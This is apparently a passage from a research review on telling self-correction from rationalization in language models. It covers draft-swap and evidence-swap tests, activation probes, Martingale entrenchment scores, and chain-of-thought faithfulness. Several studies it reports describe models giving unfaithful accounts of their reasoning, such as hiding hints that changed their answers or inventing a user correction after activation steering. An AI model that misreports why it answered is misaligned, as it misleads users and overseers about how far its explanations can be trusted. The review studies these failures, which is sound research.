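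The whole system raised Kimi K2.5's pass rate on 1,899 tasks from 15.4% to 21.4%. Most of the gain came before any rewriting. Removing the checklist from the drafting prompt lowered the pass rate by 3.1 points, while removing the rewrite step lowered it by 1.3 points. The rewrite step ran on about 62% of tasks, so nearly 1,200 rewrites produced a net gain of 24 passes. Without that step, the system used about a third fewer tokens.

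The rewrite step is not guaranteed to add only verified improvements, although Qi and colleagues write that it is. The system accepts any rewrite that is not empty and never reruns the checking programs, so an edit that fixes one rule violation can introduce another unnoticed. Running those programs on the rewritten answer, and keeping the draft unless the number of violations has fallen, would catch some of these cases with almost no extra computation.

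A language model writes the checks, and it can misread a rule. The checks are also limited to what code can test. A program can confirm that an answer contains a required term or has the right number of bullet points, but it usually can't tell whether a name or date is correct without evidence to compare it with.

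## Tests that separate correction from rationalization

If a model keeps its draft answer after reading the evidence, the result looks the same whether it checked the draft or merely defended it. The two differ in what the model would have done with a different draft or different evidence. Correction depends on whether the draft is right and what the evidence says. Rationalization defends an answer the model has already settled on, and would have defended a different one equally well. Four tests follow from these definitions.

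| Test | If the step corrects | If the step rationalizes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the draft, keep the evidence | The final answer stays much the same | The final answer follows the new draft |
| Swap the evidence, keep the draft | The final answer follows good evidence | The final answer stays with the draft |
| Compare right and wrong drafts | The model changes wrong drafts more often | The model changes both equally rarely |
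| Look for a settled answer before the reasoning | The reasoning can still change the answer | The answer is fixed from the start |

Passing both swapping tests is not enough to show that a model is correcting its draft. A model that copied whatever passage it read would also pass, because it would ignore the draft and follow the evidence, but it would adopt every error in the passages.

### Swapping the draft

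Kumaran and colleagues used this test as a control, and Gemma rejected most of the wrong answers they planted on an easy question. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the test to judgments with no clear right answer. Fifteen models compared pairs of AI-written replies, picked one from each pair as better, and gave reasons. The next message told the model, in a neutral tone, that it had chosen the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger.

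Nine of the models accepted the false claim about which reply they had preferred in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 criticised one reply as unhelpful and repetitive. After a message said it had preferred that reply, it praised the same text as focused and clear. People did much worse on a similar task. Wu showed 50 participants replies they had rejected as if they had chosen them, and they noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. The models' task was easier because their own earlier message was still in the prompt.

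The reasons in that message seem to matter a great deal for some models. When it contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% when the reasons were included. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept the false claim, while six caught the swap almost every time with or without the reasons. Including the reasons therefore makes a swapped draft easier to detect for at least some models, but detecting a swap doesn't show that a model can judge whether the original draft was right.

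Swapping the draft measures how much the final answer depends on it. The swap can show that this dependence is excessive only if the evidence is strong enough to settle the question. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes recognise an inserted message as not their own, so planted drafts may also work differently from real ones.

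### Swapping the evidence

Llama's revisions in *Return or Revise?* clearly depended on the evidence, so the model was not always defending its draft. But much of that evidence was irrelevant, so revising in response to evidence does not by itself show correction.

An experimenter can test whether a model relied on the reasons it gives. *Position* (2026) describes a check in which the experimenter changes the factor the model called decisive in its written reasoning, then asks the question again. If the model wrote that it kept a draft because of the second passage, the experimenter removes that passage. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have relied on the passage. But the other passages may have been enough to support the answer, so an unchanged answer is only suggestive.

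An unchanged answer is also ambiguous because the model may have failed to register the new evidence, or may have registered it and answered as before. Some of Xiao and Yu's search agents, for instance, opened the counter-evidence and still gave the wrong answer. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) looked inside 16 models to see whether they had registered the state of the evidence.

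The researchers built three versions of each of 2,391 questions, with five documents in each version. In the first version one document gave the answer, in the second none did, and in the third two documents gave different answers. The researchers replaced the names in the documents with invented ones so that the models could not answer from memory. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the three versions apart using the model's activations (the numbers it computes inside one layer) at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

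The classifier was right 69% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers also instructed the models to answer, refuse or report a conflict. Ten of the models were right no more than 36% of the time with any prompt the researchers tried, and chance is 33%. Small models tended to answer regardless of what the documents contained. The gap between prompting and the classifier was smaller in models that follow instructions well. With its best prompt, gpt-oss-20b matched the classifier's 82%, and Qwen3-4B reached 80%, compared with the classifier's 89%.

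So a model can hold information about a conflict that its answer doesn't reflect. Whether the model could have used that information is less certain. The classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples, and the prompted models had no such training. Each conflict also paired a document with a copy whose answer had been changed, so the classifier may have learned partly to detect near-duplicates. When Huq and colleagues copied activations from one example into another, the generated text usually changed substantially, but they conclude that the signal does not fully explain what the models write.

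The result suggests that a draft-first design could use a gate that reads the model's activations instead of asking the model for a verdict. The gate would need testing with a draft in the prompt, because the draft might change the activations too.

### Comparing changes to right and wrong drafts

Repair and harm rates approximate the third test. But when a question has many possible answers, it is better to compare how often the model changes right drafts with how often it changes wrong ones, because a wrong draft can turn into another wrong answer.

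A model can produce a gap between the two rates without checking anything, so the gap alone doesn't prove that it checked. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and it gets half of them right 90% of the time and the other half right 50% of the time. It "reviews" each draft by giving a fresh random answer that ignores the draft.

| | Share of all drafts | Changed by the fresh answer |
|---|---|---|
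| Right drafts | 70% | 24% |
| Wrong drafts | 30% | 57% |

The model changes wrong drafts more than twice as often as right ones, because wrong drafts come mostly from questions it answers inconsistently. It corrects 17% of all drafts and makes another 17% wrong, so accuracy stays at 70%. The difference in change rates is therefore evidence of judgment only if the review step does better than an independent second answer from the same model. For the same reason, Ning and colleagues compared a reviewer that had a draft with one that did not.

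The comparison also requires known correct answers, so it can't be used for forecasts, contested questions or most of what people ask chatbots. For those cases, researchers have tried to detect stubborn reasoning from the pattern of a model's beliefs alone.

### Updates that should not be predictable

A reasoner that follows Bayes' rule cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower its probability for a claim on average. If it gives the claim a 60% probability and expects the next document to raise that to 70% on average, it already has grounds for 70%.

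Suppose a claim stands at 60%, and a test comes out positive 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A positive result raises the belief to 86%, and a negative one lowers it to 27%. The chance of a positive result is 56%, so the average belief after the test is 0.56 × 86% + 0.44 × 27%, which is 60% again. In symbols, the property is

E[belief after | belief before = p] = p

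where E stands for the average. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same idea to a model's own sequence of answers, in which its belief should not shift systematically as the sequence grows.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a measurement. They take many questions, record the belief before and after each step of reasoning, and fit a straight line:

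change in belief = M × (belief before) + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. For a Bayesian it should be zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. If two beliefs start 50 points apart and the score is 0.1, the next step widens the gap by 5 points on average.

The six models tested were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The questions came from prediction sites, from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds (r/ChangeMyView), and from decisions on whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. The models were given no special instruction, told to be critical of their prior opinion, or told to argue only for their existing belief. The table shows averages, calculated from the published results,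 of the six models' scores when they reasoned step by step.

| Instruction | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Paper decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Be critical of your prior opinion | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| Argue only for your existing belief | 0.062 | 0.112 | −0.002 |

Of the 54 scores behind this table, 51 were positive. The critical instruction roughly halved the average score in forecasting and made little difference elsewhere. Debate between two copies of a model worked better for forecasts, where none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero.

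The bottom right cell is a reason to be cautious about the measure. An instruction to argue for one side should produce the most entrenchment, but in paper decisions three of the six models had negative scores under that instruction. He et al. report an average of 0.086 for all the step-by-step scores in that domain, which matches their individual results only if the negative scores are counted as positive. With the negative signs kept, the average is 0.057.

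The researchers also compared Martingale Scores with accuracy, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a probability and what happened. Lower Brier scores are better, and guessing 50% every time earns 0.25. In forecasting, setups with Martingale Scores near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, and those with Martingale Scores around 0.04 did worse than guessing. The researchers acknowledge that they did not demonstrate this link for paper decisions, and ChangeMyView questions have no answer key.

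### When underconfidence looks like entrenchment

A positive score alone does not show that a model mishandled evidence. For example, a cautious reasoner might assign a probability of 0.6 to claims that are true 80% of the time and 0.4 to claims that are true 20% of the time. It then receives perfect evidence on every claim and moves each belief to 1 or 0.

| Belief before | Share of claims that are true | Average belief after | Average change |
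|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.8 | +0.2 |

The change rises by 0.4 while the starting belief rises by 0.2, so the slope is +2. By this measure the reasoner is extremely entrenched, although its only fault was being underconfident at the start, and it ends with every belief correct.

The martingale property is about averages under the reasoner's own probabilities, while the regression uses averages over real questions. The two agree only if the starting beliefs are calibrated, meaning that claims held at 60% are true 60% of the time. Overconfidence biases the slope downward. If claims held at 90% are true 70% of the time and claims held at 10% are true 30% of the time, evidence that always reveals the right answer gives a slope of −0.5. An overconfident model could therefore be entrenched and still have a slope of zero, because the two effects can cancel.

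Where the truth is known, accuracy can help tell these cases apart. The cautious reasoner's forecasts became perfect, but in the forecasting experiment, higher scores went with worse forecasts. This is evidence that harmless underconfidence does not fully explain the experiment's results. Accuracy can't be checked this way on ChangeMyView, where step-by-step scores were highest.

Random error in measuring beliefs also distorts the score. If a measurement puts the first belief too high by chance, the next one will probably look like a fall. With M as the true slope, V as the variance of the true starting beliefs and σ² as the variance of the error, the expected score is

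(MV − σ²) / (V + σ²)

A perfect Bayesian would score −0.06 if starting beliefs had a standard deviation of 20 points and errors of about 5 points. That is farther from zero than most of the step-by-step forecasting scores. Independent errors of this kind would make the published scores too low, so they cannot explain why most were positive.

The measurement method could explain some of the result. He and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning and estimate a probability before the first step and after each one. The prompt asked for GPT-4o's own assessment as "an independent third-party observer". The scores therefore measure how the text changes a reader's estimate rather than what the model that wrote it believed. A model that repeated one opinion at greater length could look entrenched if the repetition moved GPT-4o's estimates further toward that opinion.

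GPT-4o's ratings correlated well with two people's ratings (0.88 and 0.72, on about 20 problems each). But the people answered the same question as GPT-4o, so their agreement does not show that the ratings measure the model's own belief.

### Looking for an answer before the reasoning

The last of the four tests tries to predict the model's answer from its activations. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models yes-or-no questions and asked them to reason before answering. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations at the last token before the reasoning. The probe's score is how often it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

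The probe scored above 0.98 in every model on questions about anachronisms and about whether a social interaction is acceptable. It scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, one of the tasks where reasoning helped accuracy most. So the models seemed to work out an answer through reasoning only when they needed to, and otherwise to have one before they began.

Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. This flipped the answer often, and more often than equally large pushes in random directions did. The written reasoning changed to match the new answer. Sometimes the model invented a premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and sometimes it stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

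An answer that a probe can predict can still change. When the researchers replaced the reasoning on anachronism questions with a misleading version, more than half of the answers flipped in every model, although the probe had predicted the original answers almost perfectly. The researchers also kept pushing the activations along the probe's direction throughout the reasoning, so the resulting flips show that this direction affects the answer, but not that the model had chosen its answer before it began reasoning.

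Much larger reasoning models show a similar split between easy and hard questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at each point in their reasoning: using a probe, cutting the reasoning short and requiring an answer, and having another model read the text so far. On general-knowledge questions (MMLU), the first two methods predicted the answer long before the third. On very hard science questions (GPQA), all three started near chance and tended to improve together, more closely in DeepSeek-R1 than in GPT-OSS.

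Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the general questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. Backtracking and other second thoughts appeared almost only in responses where the probe had detected a large change of belief, so they were more than a habit of style. However, Boppana and colleagues could not consistently show that they coincided with the change.

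Also, a probe that seems to detect a model's decision may only be detecting the next word the model will write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained probes on puzzles with several candidates and applied them just before the model first named a candidate it later rejected. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified the name about to appear 96.6% of the time and the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

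The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions with extended reasoning on. The final answer was much easier to detect than the next option the model would mention, even before it had mentioned any option. The two experiments used different models, tasks and types of probe, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. Anyone who claims to have found a settled answer should at least check that the probe isn't just detecting the next word.

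### Walking to the car wash

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied a case in which the early answer is wrong. The question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash the car. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Jo ran Qwen3-8B 210 times, under five system prompts and with extended thinking on or off. It recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and made no recommendation in the other six runs, so 95% of its recommendations were wrong.

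Thinking helped few of them. Nine of the ten correct answers came with thinking on, but that is nine out of 105 runs. The benefit looked larger in an early version of the experiment because a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 31 runs before they reached an answer. When Jo raised the limit to 4,096, most of the benefit disappeared.

The worst results came from a prompt that required a fixed answer structure with a slot for an action. Every run with this prompt recommended walking, with or without thinking. Jo suggests that the slot locks the model into an early answer. The evidence for that is thin, because a longer prompt with the same structure gave 17 wrong answers out of 20 with thinking on, no worse than with no system prompt.

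Jo also used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to interpret Qwen3-8B's activations just before it committed to an answer. The second model's output was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. The output was also "walk" in five of the six runs where Qwen3-8B went on to recommend driving, which suggests that reasoning can occasionally overturn an early leaning. These numbers are small, and the second model's success depended heavily on how Jo worded the question.

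The study tests only one question on one small model, and it cannot distinguish rationalization from misreading. If the model overlooks that the car has to come along, it would choose walking for a 100-metre trip without rationalizing. Replacing its draft answer with "drive" would help separate the two explanations. If the model then defended "drive" just as fluently, it would be rationalizing, whereas if it argued its way back to walking, it would be misreading the problem.

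### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it describes how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) lists four requirements: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Experimenters have to intervene to establish all four, because, as *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out, even a fully consistent chain may be an explanation added after the fact.

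In one kind of intervention, researchers plant a hint and check whether the model mentions it. In earlier work that Young (2026) reviews in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open reasoning models, with 498 questions and six types of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training than on size.

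Models may acknowledge a hint less often in the final answers users see than in their thinking text. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the thinking text acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. The exact rates depend on the classification method. Young cites a comparison in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

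The hint test shows whether the model leaves a cause of its answer out of its written reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether the steps it does write affect the answer. They inserted an error into one step of a correct solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. On school maths, it nearly always reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

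Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning mostly doesn't affect a model's answers on easy tasks but has a substantial effect on hard ones. They attribute almost none of the variation to the kind of error, but their figures suggest it can matter more. On multistep arithmetic, the model followed a wrong number 64.5% of the time and a wrong statement no more than 24.2% of the time.

Editing the text may also exaggerate how much a step matters, since the model can react to the visible inconsistency. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, left the text unchanged and replaced the activations at one step with those from a run in which that step had a different result. On lookup problems of two to six steps, this switched Qwen3-4B's answer to the predicted alternative 76.9% of the time, compared with 88.2% for editing the text. But replacing the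 activations at the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time, so the technique's limits may explain part of the gap.

In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the figure fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones, while the larger model showed almost no trend. The smaller model's trend with difficulty is the reverse of the one Jia and Mu found. Difficulty alone therefore does not tell us whether a model depends on its written steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that a better guide is whether the model needs the reasoning to get the answer.

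### Why a true answer can have a misleading explanation

If a model can find an answer without its written reasoning, that reasoning need not be accurate. In school maths problems given to Gemma, for example, the written solution contains a false step, but the model still works out the right result, and the correction never appears in the text. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes the same behaviour in unaltered reasoning and calls it silent error correction. A reader who checks only the final number would accept the faulty explanation too.

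A model can also give a reason for an answer that had a different cause. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), the user asked for a haiku about a quark, and the researchers inserted the concept "antibiotic" into the model's activations. The model falsely wrote in its reasoning that the user had corrected the request to antibiotics, then wrote a haiku about them. The invented correction is easy to spot because the haiku is on the wrong subject. If the inserted concept had matched the request, the same process could have produced a correct haiku and a plausible explanation for it.

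In a draft-first system, a model might keep a correct draft that it knows from memory and cite a passage that had no influence on the decision. Neither accuracy tests nor training that rewards only the final answer can detect this. The user gets the right answer but a misleading reason to trust the system, since the model may cite a passage just as readily when its next draft is wrong. Removing the cited passage and asking again is an easy way to check whether it influenced the answer, provided that the other passages do not support the same answer.
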